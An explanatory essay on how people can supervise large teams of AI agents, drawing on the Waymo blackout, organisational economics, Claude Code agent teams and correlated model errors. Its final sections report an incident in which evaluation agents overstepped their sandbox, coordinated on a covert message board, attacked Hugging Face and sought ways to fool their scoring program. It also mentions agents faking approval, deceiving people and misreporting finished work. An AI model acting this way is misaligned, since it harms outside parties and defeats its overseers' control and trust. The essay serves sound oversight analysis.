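This worked for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that traffic lights began failing around noon but at first caused its cars no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at intersections waiting for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

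Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that the count includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), filed with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes the consequences. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline was supposed to work when other arrangements failed, but the same surge also slowed it.

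Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's own explanation is consistent with his view. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company says it set the rules for confirmation requests during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The fleet had since outgrown them.

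### Staffing for an average day

People might not notice such a problem in advance. Suppose a service has 1,000 cars, each with a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute, and each request takes an assistant a minute. On average, ten cars need help at once. If they need it for unrelated reasons, 20 assistants are enough for all but one or two minutes in a thousand. Larger fleets look easier to staff, because unrelated requests even out as their number grows.

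Now suppose the power fails in part of the city, and 300 cars there each ask for help after every five minutes of driving. If each request takes a minute to handle and someone always answers at once, the cars will send 50 requests a minute. But 20 assistants can handle only 20 a minute, even if they ignore the rest of the fleet. Each car would then repeatedly drive for five minutes, wait for nine and receive help for one. To answer those cars without delay, the company would need 50 assistants for them alone, and most of those assistants would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

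An agent team can have a similar surge. If the payment provider changes its interface overnight, a hundred agents may stop with the same question the next morning. Answering each agent separately would take the manager five hours at three minutes per answer.

Answering the question once takes less time. Waymo has since built a way to mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there have the context they need and send fewer requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and SFCTA reports that Waymo now has a system for deciding which problems to handle first. For software agents, a program could group similar questions and show the manager one question with a count of the agents waiting. A wrong answer would then reach all hundred agents, so the manager should spend more than three minutes on the question.

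Ranking requests helps only if the ranking accounts for how they affect each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, noted that some of the stalled cars were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Likewise, a request from an agent that holds a lock on the customer database should come before requests from the nine agents waiting to use it, even if one of them asked first.

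San Francisco's supervisors also wanted more people available in an emergency. Bilal Mahmood, who had called a hearing on the outage, said Waymo needed to be able to "flex to a much larger workforce", The Voice of San Francisco reported. A software company could similarly keep a list of engineers who can help. They would need to know the billing system already, since an engineer who has never seen it can't judge much in three minutes.

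Most coding agents can wait without harming anyone, which gives them a big advantage over self-driving cars, which can stop safely only in the right place. Gioino (2026) reports that over a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. Police blamed a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). An agent that stops halfway through moving invoices between two tables could also cause trouble, so agents need to know where they can safely stop as well as when they should.

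### Limits that leave less to ask about

The manager can cut the number of requests before any filter is applied by limiting what agents can access. An agent that cannot reach the live customer database will never need permission to change it. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an essay from mid-2025, argues that familiar limits like this make agents manageable. Its author had found Claude Code's permission prompts of little use. He often didn't understand what the agent wanted to do, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many common commands. But the agent could reach only the folder it was supposed to work in, so he could approve its edits there without much risk.

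The principle of least privilege means giving each worker only the access the job requires. The essay argues that it suits agents better than people, because an employee does many tasks in a week and nobody can predict everything they will need. A company can create a new copy of an agent for each task, give it access to exactly what that task requires, and run it in an isolated workspace that usually contains no real customer data. If the result is bad, the company deletes the copy and tries again.

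On the billing project, suppose five of each agent's 200 actions an hour would change live data, and a rule sends all of these to the manager. Ten agents would produce 50 requests an hour, and a hundred would produce 500. If the agents instead worked on a copy of the database, and each proposed one tested change to the live one every four hours, the requests would fall to 2.5 and 25 an hour. If each request took three minutes, ten agents would need less than eight minutes of the manager's time per hour, but a hundred would still need 75.

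The manager would also see better evidence. If the agent that tidied the customer records had worked on a full copy, the 9,600 invoices would have gone missing only from the copy, and comparing row counts could have revealed the loss before any change reached the original.

Making actions reversible helps too, because the manager can let the agent proceed and deal with problems afterwards. Version control does this for code. The essay also recommends releasing changes gradually. Suppose faulty code would charge 5% of customers twice. Releasing it to all 200,000 customers would affect 10,000 people, while releasing it to 1% of them first would affect about 100.

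Some actions can be undone only if they are delayed. Nobody can recall an invoice that has reached a customer, but the system could hold every batch for a day before sending it. The delay helps only if someone notices the fault within the day, and it doesn't make anyone more likely to see or recognise the fault. Undoing a change also gets harder as other agents build on it, so backups protect less than they seem to when a hundred agents are at work.

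### When the job needs wider access

The same essay concedes that an agent "becomes more useful with a longer leash". Much valuable work can't be done in an isolated workspace. Someone eventually has to move the real customer records into the new billing system, connect it to the real payment provider, and find out why one customer's tax is wrong. An agent that works with invented customers might never come across the old archive that caused the problem in the example.

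Anthropic's engineers describe isolation as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. People under pressure to finish may grant broad access once and leave it in place, as many Claude Code users did with their standing rules.

The essay responds that organisations already accept such delays where mistakes are serious. Banks and hospitals could work faster with fewer reviews but choose not to, and the essay predicts that they will keep demanding proposals that people can understand. It adds that review adds relatively little delay when a decision takes a long time to carry out. A factory takes months or years to build, so a week spent reviewing the blueprint hardly matters.

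That argument is weaker for software, where agents can carry out an approved change in minutes and review is often the slowest step. The essay predicted that programmers would spend the time they saved on more code review. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, people instead reviewed a smaller share of the changes as the number of changes grew. A company with a strong reason to be careful may well avoid this, but it has to work to maintain the limits.

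One reader commenting on the essay also objected that isolation works only while agents cannot break out, and that human approval works only while they cannot talk people into approving their plans. The author mostly sets this objection aside because he doubts that AI will become superintelligent. For current agents, the objection is a reason to test the limits regularly and to put more than one limit between an agent and anything irreplaceable.

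A manager can often limit wider access to a few agents. If ten of the hundred agents may change live data, and each proposes one tested change every two hours, the manager has five changes an hour to review. Even at ten minutes each, the reviews take 50 minutes of every hour, leaving little time for anything else. The other ninety can't damage the live system directly, but they can write faulty code that one of the ten then installs. In those ten minutes, the manager therefore has to check the work behind the change as well as the command that makes it live.

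## Supervising through a lead agent

A manager of a hundred agents can spend most of every hour on reviews, even if only a few of the agents can change live data. A lead agent could take over much of this work by assigning tasks, answering routine questions and summarising results. The team could then grow without giving the manager more to read. But the manager's instructions and the agents' results would both pass through the lead agent.

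### Reach and control loss

If the manager and each lead can direct at most ten agents, the manager can reach ten workers directly, 100 through one level of leads, and 1,000 through two. In each case the manager receives ten 500-word reports a round, so the average space for each worker falls from 500 words to 50, and then to 5.

| Levels of agents | Workers | Leads | Words the manager reads per worker | Intent preserved, at 90% per level | Workers' worth of effort that misses the intent |
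|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 500 | 90% | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 81% | 19 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 110 | 5 | 73% | 271 |

The last two columns apply economist Oliver Williamson's model of why firms do not grow forever. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) defines control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If each level preserves a fraction a, then n levels preserve aⁿ. Three levels at 90% therefore preserve 0.9³, or about 73%, and the rest is control loss. The 90% is only an illustration, since the real figure would depend on the agents and the work.

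Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) explain in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* that Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In one, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Williamson argued that firms lose information in a similar way. He added that a busy executive can take in news from a new department only by giving up detail about the others.

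This loss can happen even when the lead and the worker are both trying to do what the manager wants. The manager of the billing project might tell a lead to round only the final total of each invoice. The lead tells a worker to "round the totals", and the worker also rounds the subtotal for each product.

A company may keep adding levels of agents even as the manager loses control, because profit can still grow. Suppose an agent's work is worth twice its cost when it fully serves the manager's intent, leads cost as much as workers, and each level preserves 90% of that intent. Profit then grows up to the fifth level, which has 100,000 workers. By then, 41% of the work misses the manager's intent, so profit would be a poor indicator of whether the manager still has control.

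### When the pattern breaks

The 73% figure is based on the assumptions that every level loses the same share, that no level recovers what an earlier one lost, and that the workers learn the manager's intent only through the chain. It also counts every part of the intent equally, whether the missing 27% concerns the layout of an invoice or a rule against touching the archive.

Economists have disputed the second assumption. Marris and Mueller argued that effective monitoring could correct errors between levels, so that a firm could grow without limit and stay efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn rejected this, arguing that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original. Their objection is good if each level sees only the previous level's version. A company with software agents can do better, because it can store the manager's original instruction and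 compare the work with it. If each level lost 10% and a check recovered half of that loss, three levels would preserve 0.95³, or 86%.

Software can also send the manager's exact words to a thousand workers, though the workers may still misunderstand them.

Clear goals help when workers can test their own results. A worker that can run a test for "each customer pays once" does not need its lead to explain the rule. In the translation of Bun, one test suite checked every agent's work.

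Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think control loss also grows over time. They simulated an honest subordinate and a superior who gives orders and asks for information. A superior who knows less asks less relevant questions, gets less useful answers and then gives worse orders. In eight of the ten runs they present, control collapsed suddenly and did not recover within 100 rounds of decisions.

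The collapse depends heavily on how fast the model makes answers worsen as questions worsen. In an earlier version, the quality of the answers fell in proportion to the quality of the questions, and control never collapsed. The researchers considered the proportional decline unrealistic and made the answers worsen faster. They acknowledge that the model proves nothing, but the spiral it describes is plausible for a manager who reads only leads' reports for months. Opening a few workers' files would give the manager information that had not passed through the chain.

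### RoboLeader

In two US Army experiments, people supervised simulated robots through an intermediate agent called RoboLeader. In the first (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010, *RoboLeader*), 30 people searched a town for ten insurgents and ten improvised bombs. Each person had four robots in one session and eight in another. Six times per session, a robot needed a new route because of an obstacle or new intelligence. One group had to notice this and plan the route themselves. The other group could accept or change a route that RoboLeader proposed.

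| Average result | 4 robots, no RoboLeader | 4 robots, RoboLeader | 8 robots, no RoboLeader | 8 robots, RoboLeader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 20 | 15.0 | 15.4 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| Score on questions about the situation | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Reported workload | 67 | 61 | 71 | 67 |

RoboLeader shortened the average session from 23.8 to 20.7 minutes. It did not significantly change the number of targets people found, their awareness of the situation or their workload. Doubling the number of robots made all three worse, with or without RoboLeader.

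People with RoboLeader also enlarged the robots' video feeds less often, which Chen and colleagues describe as complacency. That may be too harsh, because the number of clicks did not significantly predict how many targets a person found. People with RoboLeader found as many targets in less time, or about 18% more per minute. Still, automating the route planning did not make up for the extra robots. A lead agent might likewise help a manager finish sooner without helping them notice more faults.

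The second experiment was more favourable. In *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and Qu, 2011), 28 people used four ground robots to surround a moving truck. They succeeded 63% of the time when working manually and 89% of the time with RoboLeader's help, and they reported a lower workload when it helped. RoboLeader did best when it controlled the chase by itself.

Surrounding a truck is a clear goal that software can turn into distances and routes. RoboLeader also received the robots' positions directly, so it did not have to rely on their reports. A lead agent that interprets a manager's wishes and reads ten written reports has more opportunities to lose information. The two experiments are therefore better evidence about people's attention than about control loss.

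A lead may also give bad advice. *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* describes a version of the task with four robots in which RoboLeader was 60% or 90% reliable and was prone to either false alarms or misses. A manager needs different precautions for these two errors. A false alarm produces a needless proposal, which the manager can reject, but after a miss the manager has no proposal to judge and can find the problem only by checking the other agents directly.

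### Agent teams in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead agent that developers can already use, though the feature is experimental and off by default. The developer's main session becomes the lead and starts other sessions, called teammates. The teammates work separately, message each other directly and, in most set-ups, share a task list. Anthropic sets no hard limit on the number of teammates but recommends starting with three to five.

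Teammates cannot create their own teammates, so the feature does not allow the three-level hierarchy described above. Osmani (2026) says in *Claude Code Swarms* that this limit is deliberate, partly to prevent a loss of human oversight. But a team can form without the person asking for one. Once the feature is on, a helper agent that Claude names usually starts as a teammate, without Claude Code asking the person to confirm.

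Teammates do not see the lead's conversation with the manager. They receive the lead's instructions and load the project's standing instruction file. A manager who mentions a rule in conversation therefore depends on the lead to repeat it. If the manager writes the rule in the project file, every teammate gets the original wording.

The design leaves the person several ways to step in:

| Point of control | What the person can do | Limits |
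|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Answer teammates' requests, which appear in the lead's session | Teammates normally inherit the lead's permission mode, so turning off checks for the lead turns them off for the team |
| Reading the work | Select a teammate from a list and open its transcript | The person has to choose which one to open |
| Redirecting | Write to a teammate directly or interrupt what it is doing | The teammate may already have acted |
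| Stopping | Stop a selected teammate with one key, or have the lead ask it to shut down | A teammate can refuse the lead's request, and first finishes the step it is on |

The person can change a teammate's permission mode once the teammate is running, but cannot choose a different mode for each teammate beforehand. All the prompts arrive in one place, so a busy team can produce a stream of them. Anthropic suggests approving common operations in advance, which reduces interruptions but also means the person sees fewer of the team's actions.

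When a teammate stops, Claude Code automatically sends the teammate's final answer to the lead, which combines the findings. The lead sometimes treats the team's work as finished when it isn't. The task list is an imperfect check because teammates sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as complete, so a manager may have to open the work to see whether a task is done.

### Why one agent cannot consent for the manager

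If the manager refuses to let one teammate delete old customer records, that teammate could ask another to delete them, or tell it that the manager had agreed. If the second teammate believed the message, it might delete the records thinking it had the manager's permission.

When one agent messages another, Claude Code tells the recipient that the message came from another Claude session, not from the user. Under its rules, a teammate cannot answer a permission prompt or give consent on the user's behalf, and cannot get around a refusal by passing the action to another agent. In auto mode, a filter also reviews each message before delivery. It treats another agent's claim of approval as untrusted and can block the message.

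These rules keep each authorisation tied to the person responsible for it, but they do not ensure that the rest of a message is true. A teammate could still pass on a wrong tax rate, and the other could accept it without anyone's approval. The protection also depends on the permissions already in place. If the manager has approved all database commands in advance, the second teammate can delete the records without claiming that anyone agreed.

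### Plans approved on arrival

In February 2026, Osmani described a plan approval step in which a teammate could read the project but not change it until the lead approved its plan. The lead could reject the plan and ask for a revision. The person could influence these decisions by telling the lead, for example, to reject any plan that changes the database structure.

The October 2026 documentation describes a different process, in which a teammate that starts while the lead is in plan mode still prepares its plan without editing anything, then sends the lead an approval request. Claude Code approves the request as soon as it arrives, and the lead does not review it. Anthropic calls this a designed exception to the rule that the person answers teammates' permission requests.

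No person gives permission in either version, so neither is plan approval in the sense used so far. In the earlier version, the lead at least made a judgment, which the manager could guide. In the later one, approval signals that the planning phase has ended. A log might list a hundred approved plans that neither a person nor a lead had considered.

The planning phase can still be useful, because a teammate that has to read before it edits may notice the archive, and a reviewer can later compare its plan with the finished work. But no one can refuse the plan before work begins. In the earlier worked example, plan approval gave the manager a 10% chance of controlling a serious fault. Automatic approval would reduce this to zero unless the manager happened to open the teammate's session and interrupt it in time.

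How much protection this removes depends on the fault. A lead told to reject changes to the database's structure would probably have approved the plan to tidy the customer records, because the plan's five steps did not mention the rule the agent later changed. But a lead told to match customers only by tax number could have rejected a plan that matched them by name.

The remaining human check is the permission prompt for a single action, and people have done badly at reviewing these prompts. A manager who wants to approve a plan can ask a teammate to write one as a complete task and then stop, so that the manager can read it before assigning the work. Claude Code also lets a company run its own checks when an agent creates or completes a task, and these can block the step. A check could block the tidy-up from being marked complete if rows had disappeared from the archive, but it would only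 detect the loss after it happened.

### How large a team is worth monitoring

Economists have long studied how employers can supervise workers whose effort they cannot see. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) applies this approach to a team of identical AI agents. Each agent chooses how hard to work and receives a fixed payment plus a bonus tied to a measure of the team's output. The agents dislike both effort and uncertain pay, and the measure gets noisier as the team grows.

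In Ray's basic model, the best bonus per unit of measured output is:

b = q / (1 + r × c × σ² × G(n))

Here q is the value of a unit of output, r is the agents' dislike of risk, c is their cost of effort, and σ² is the uncertainty in the measurement. G(n) describes how the noise grows with the number of agents, n. A large team with noisy measurements should have a weaker bonus, because the agents would otherwise need compensation for the risk that bad luck reduces their pay.

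The designer can also choose the team's size. Suppose G(n) is n² and r × c × σ² is 0.01. The most profitable team has ten agents and a bonus of half of q. If σ² quadruples, the most profitable team shrinks to five agents and the bonus stays the same. For a team of a hundred to be the most profitable, σ² would have to fall to a hundredth of its original value.

Ray then adds a supervising agent, which can spend resources to make the measurement more accurate. Because monitoring takes resources, the supervisor also needs a reward for doing it, which creates a second incentive problem. Larger teams require more monitoring effort. If agents differ in quality, the best arrangement in the model pairs the best supervisors with the best workers. A company that put a cheap lead in charge of its strongest agents to save money would be doing the opposite.

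The assumptions about rewards are hard to apply to Claude Code. Ray suggests that a machine might dislike uncertain pay because a very low payment could exhaust its budget and shut it down, but an agent on the billing project isn't paid. The advice to limit a team when its work is hard to measure still seems reasonable, but for a different reason. The manager would have trouble finding the faults.

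### Choosing who checks whom

Even a diligent lead may not understand every worker's task. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) examine this problem for workers such as engineers and scientists. They place tasks along a line, with the employer's expertise at one end. Someone who makes an effort learns the answer to their own task, which is probably also the answer to nearby tasks. The employer can therefore judge a worker's report by comparing it with a neighbour's.

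In their model, two tasks at distance d have the same answer with probability (1 + e^(−λd)) / 2, where λ controls how quickly tasks become unrelated as the distance grows. When λ is 2, the answers match 91% of the time at a distance of 0.1 but only 57% at a distance of 1, little better than a coin toss. A manager who understands invoices may therefore judge a distant task poorly, while an agent that worked on a task close to that one could judge it well.

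The cheapest reliable arrangement is a chain in which the employer uses their own knowledge to judge the nearest worker, then uses that worker's report to help judge the next, and so on. Each worker has a reason to make an effort regardless of what workers further down the chain do. If two workers judged each other, each might make an effort only if they expected the other to. The manager of a billing team could similarly start with an agent whose work they can check, then use its findings to examine related work. They would have much less reason for confidence if two agents merely approved each other's reports.

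The chain leads the employer to assign too much work near its own expertise, where monitoring is easier, and to explore too little elsewhere. Ichihashi and colleagues show that secret, random assignments can reduce this problem. Most workers get the tasks that are best for the project, but occasionally some get closely related tasks and large bonuses if their reports hold up when checked against each other. Since no one knows who is in such a group, everyone has a reason to work.

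This solution relies on self-interested workers who are paid by results and can reason about one another's incentives. AI agents could also receive secret, overlapping tasks, and comparing their answers would reveal some mistakes. But without a reward they value, the secrecy would not make them try harder.

### Whether inspection can deter an agent

Inspection can prevent misconduct in work that nobody inspects if the worker fears being caught. Suppose an employee gains g by skipping a test and loses L if the manager discovers it. The threat works on a self-interested employee when:

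probability of discovery × L > g

With three random checks among a hundred workers and a detection rate of 0.6, a careless worker has a 1.8% chance of being caught. To deter carelessness, the penalty must then be more than 56 times the gain from it. Losing a job could easily be that much worse than spending an extra hour on tests. Three checks might therefore keep many of the other 97 people careful, in which case S, the share of faults that reach the manager, would understate the value of checking.

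Calvo and Wellisz (1978) used a related idea to challenge Williamson. They argued that adding levels does not limit the size of a firm if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them, though control loss may limit it if they can. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn respond that the argument needs "brave additional assumptions" and cite a later mathematical refutation by Camacho and White.

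For a threat to deter an AI agent, the agent would have to expect a possible inspection, care about the penalty and be able to choose not to commit the fault. An agent that misunderstands a tax rule fails the last condition, because it does not know it is doing anything wrong. A penalty is also hard to find. The company can end the agent's session, but the session was going to end anyway. Developers use rewards and penalties in training, but these change how a model tends to behave and do not give a working agent something to lose.

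Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, think the comparison with employees is more useful than this suggests. They point out that a supervising agent cannot see everything in a worker's context or reasoning, and cite tests in which models pursued goals of their own and deceived people. Such an agent might respond to the chance of inspection, but it might also behave well only where it expected a check, so the checks would have to be hard to predict.

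Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that the usual tools of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents whose decisions people cannot interpret and which operate at great speed and scale. Neither position rules out a practical test. A company could give agents tasks on which it is easy to cheat, tell half of them that an inspector will examine one piece of work in ten, and compare how often each group cheats. Any difference might only show that the agents treat the warning as another instruction, but the company could still use the result.

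Without such evidence, a manager should count only the faults that checks find or that limits prevent. Rauba and colleagues distinguish rules that restrict what can happen from payments that make people prefer one outcome to another. A manager can offer software agents little as payment but can restrict them in many ways, for example by denying a whole team access to the archive. The manager can also change every agent's instructions at once, as Sumner did, whether or not the prospect of inspection affects how the agents behave.

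## Faults that arise between agents

Inspecting workers one at a time can miss faults that arise between them. The argument for selective supervision holds only if such faults are rare or show up in something the manager examines.

### How sound work adds up to a bad result

In the simplest case, two changes conflict. Suppose one agent on the billing project changes a column of prices from euros to cents and updates every file that uses it. Another agent, working from an hour-old copy, adds a file that still treats the prices as euros. Both agents' tests pass, but the combined system bills some customers a hundred times too much.

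Agents can also come to treat a guess as fact as they pass it on. For example, one agent might assume a tax rate of 19% and write it in a shared note, and the next might use it without knowing that it was an assumption. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which agents worked in sequence on a probability estimate, and the later agents committed to a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another case from the paper, agents that criticised each other's estimates suppressed a correct minority view.

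Agents' responsibilities can overlap or leave gaps. Two agents might each send a customer the same reminder, or neither might send it because each treats it as the other's job.

Agents' combined actions sometimes have an effect that none of their plans proposed. One agent might make the system retry an unconfirmed payment after one minute instead of ten. Another might save computing time by recording confirmations every five minutes. A manager could reasonably approve both plans, but together they would make the system charge people again for payments that had gone through before their confirmations were recorded. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on where autonomous systems need human judgment, cites earlier work on accidents in which every component works as designed, and concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

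For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six experts studied about 150 logs, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 kinds of failure in teams of agents. A language model then labelled the failures in 1,642 logs from seven systems, attributing 44% to the design of the system, 32% to misalignment between agents and 24% to poor checking of the result.

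In one log, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent had read that the username had to be a phone number, but it reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervising agent did not ask why, and the logins kept failing.

The 32% is a rough measure of faults between agents. It includes cases where an agent's actions do not match its own reasoning, which can also happen to an agent working alone. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4 and failed 41% to 87% of their tasks, so the shares may differ for current agents. Still, better models would not remove every such fault. In one simulated software company, the agent playing the product officer could end a discussion before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%.

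### Forty-five pairs and 4,950

The number of pairs in a team of n agents is:

pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so the larger team has ten times as many agents but 110 times as many pairs. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of a serious fault in each round, as before, and each pair has a 0.1% chance of a serious conflict. With ten agents, the manager should expect 0.1 individual faults and 0.045 conflicts per round. With a hundred, the manager should expect 1 individual fault and 4.95 conflicts. At these invented rates, the expected number of conflicts exceeds the expected number of individual faults in any team of more than 21 agents.

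Spot checks cover pairs of agents poorly. A manager who examines three agents sees both sides of only three pairs, which is 7% of the pairs in a team of ten and 0.06% in a team of a hundred.

At most 4,950 pairs of agents can affect each other directly, and restricting communication can greatly reduce that number. If a hundred workers communicate only with a lead, there are a hundred links. If they form ten groups of ten, and only one agent from each group communicates with the other groups, there are 450 links inside the groups and 45 between them. The total of 495 is a tenth of the maximum.

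But two agents that never exchange a message still interact if they change the same table, so the manager needs to count shared files, databases and services as well as message links. Some faults arise only among three or more agents, and a hundred agents form 161,700 groups of three. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that interaction changes how often familiar single-agent faults occur, so even the 1% in the example might change as the team grows.

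### When agents make the same mistake

Agents can also fail together without communicating. If a hundred agents run on one model and the model misreads a tax rule, many of them may misread it in the same way. The more often two agents make the same mistakes, the less confidence their agreement deserves.

Suppose two agents each answer yes-or-no tax questions wrongly 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 1.2%. If each agent also makes half of the other's mistakes, that chance is 5.6%. If they always make the same mistakes, it is still 10%, so their agreement doesn't make an answer more likely to be right.

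Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
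|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

After allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed more often by only about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. Changing supplier would therefore remove only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since two models that both answered correctly would be counted as making the same error.

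Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other. A grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Similarly, a reviewer agent could approve another agent's misreading of a billing rule because it would have misread the rule the same way.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap. But if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently,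 their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

These results are evidence against relying on consensus alone. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) takes that approach, proposing redundancy and agreement among agents to improve reliability. Consensus can still remove random errors, but to catch a misunderstanding that the agents share, the manager needs evidence other than another model's opinion, such as a worked example from the tax authority.

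### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unplanned joint action by agents happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit given software weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and supposedly isolated from the others. Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

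METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face for fooling the scoring program.

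The attack on Hugging Face, which none of the tasks called for, grew out of a division of labour among the agents. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments whose results might help the others. METR concluded that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even over a long run.

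However, agents recorded in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, so this is not a clean example of sound individual work leading to a bad result. A person who read the right transcript at the right time could have seen that something was wrong without studying the whole group.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The intrusion began on July 11, and the company cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but did not know which model was behind them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police.

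People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date | What people at OpenAI could see | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to the evaluation and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
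| July 4–5 | Heavy traffic from agents put a shared software store out of service | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's public account of the attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Stolen login details that also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |

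OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to recognise that its own agents had taken part in it. By then, about eight weeks had passed since an internal team first saw the message board.

By the earlier measure of control, the main obstacle was recognizing the danger, since evidence of it had already reached people. The staff who investigated in June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. OpenAI could also stop the work, as it did on July 19, but by then Hugging Face had already been harmed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

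OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. This rule would have favoured stopping on June 27, when staff were unsure. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, in which software reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company tested this itself in hindsight, and no outside investigator has confirmed it. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response, so the account of who knew what is OpenAI's own.

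Even afterwards, nobody could read everything. METR received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At only one million tokens each, they would have taken one person about 34 working years to read. The three investigators had six days on site and used around $400,000 of computing credits to have AI agents do much of the reading. Those agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data, and others repeated the excuses of the agents they were studying. The investigators were now managing an agent team themselves, and they too had to trust work they could not read.

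### How far the incident applies to ordinary teams

The incident was more likely in an evaluation of this kind than in a software project. OpenAI had switched off safeguards against dangerous cyber activity to see what the models could do. The agents' job was to break into software, and some had enough computing budget to work for days. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The research model behind most of the activity had also trained while an earlier message board was available, and had sometimes received rewards for getting around obstacles.

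OpenAI later found that its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems in the same evaluation when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. This result is preliminary and comes from the company that sells the product, but it suggests that the 700 agents that joined the attack can't be used to estimate the risk in ordinary work, such as a billing project.

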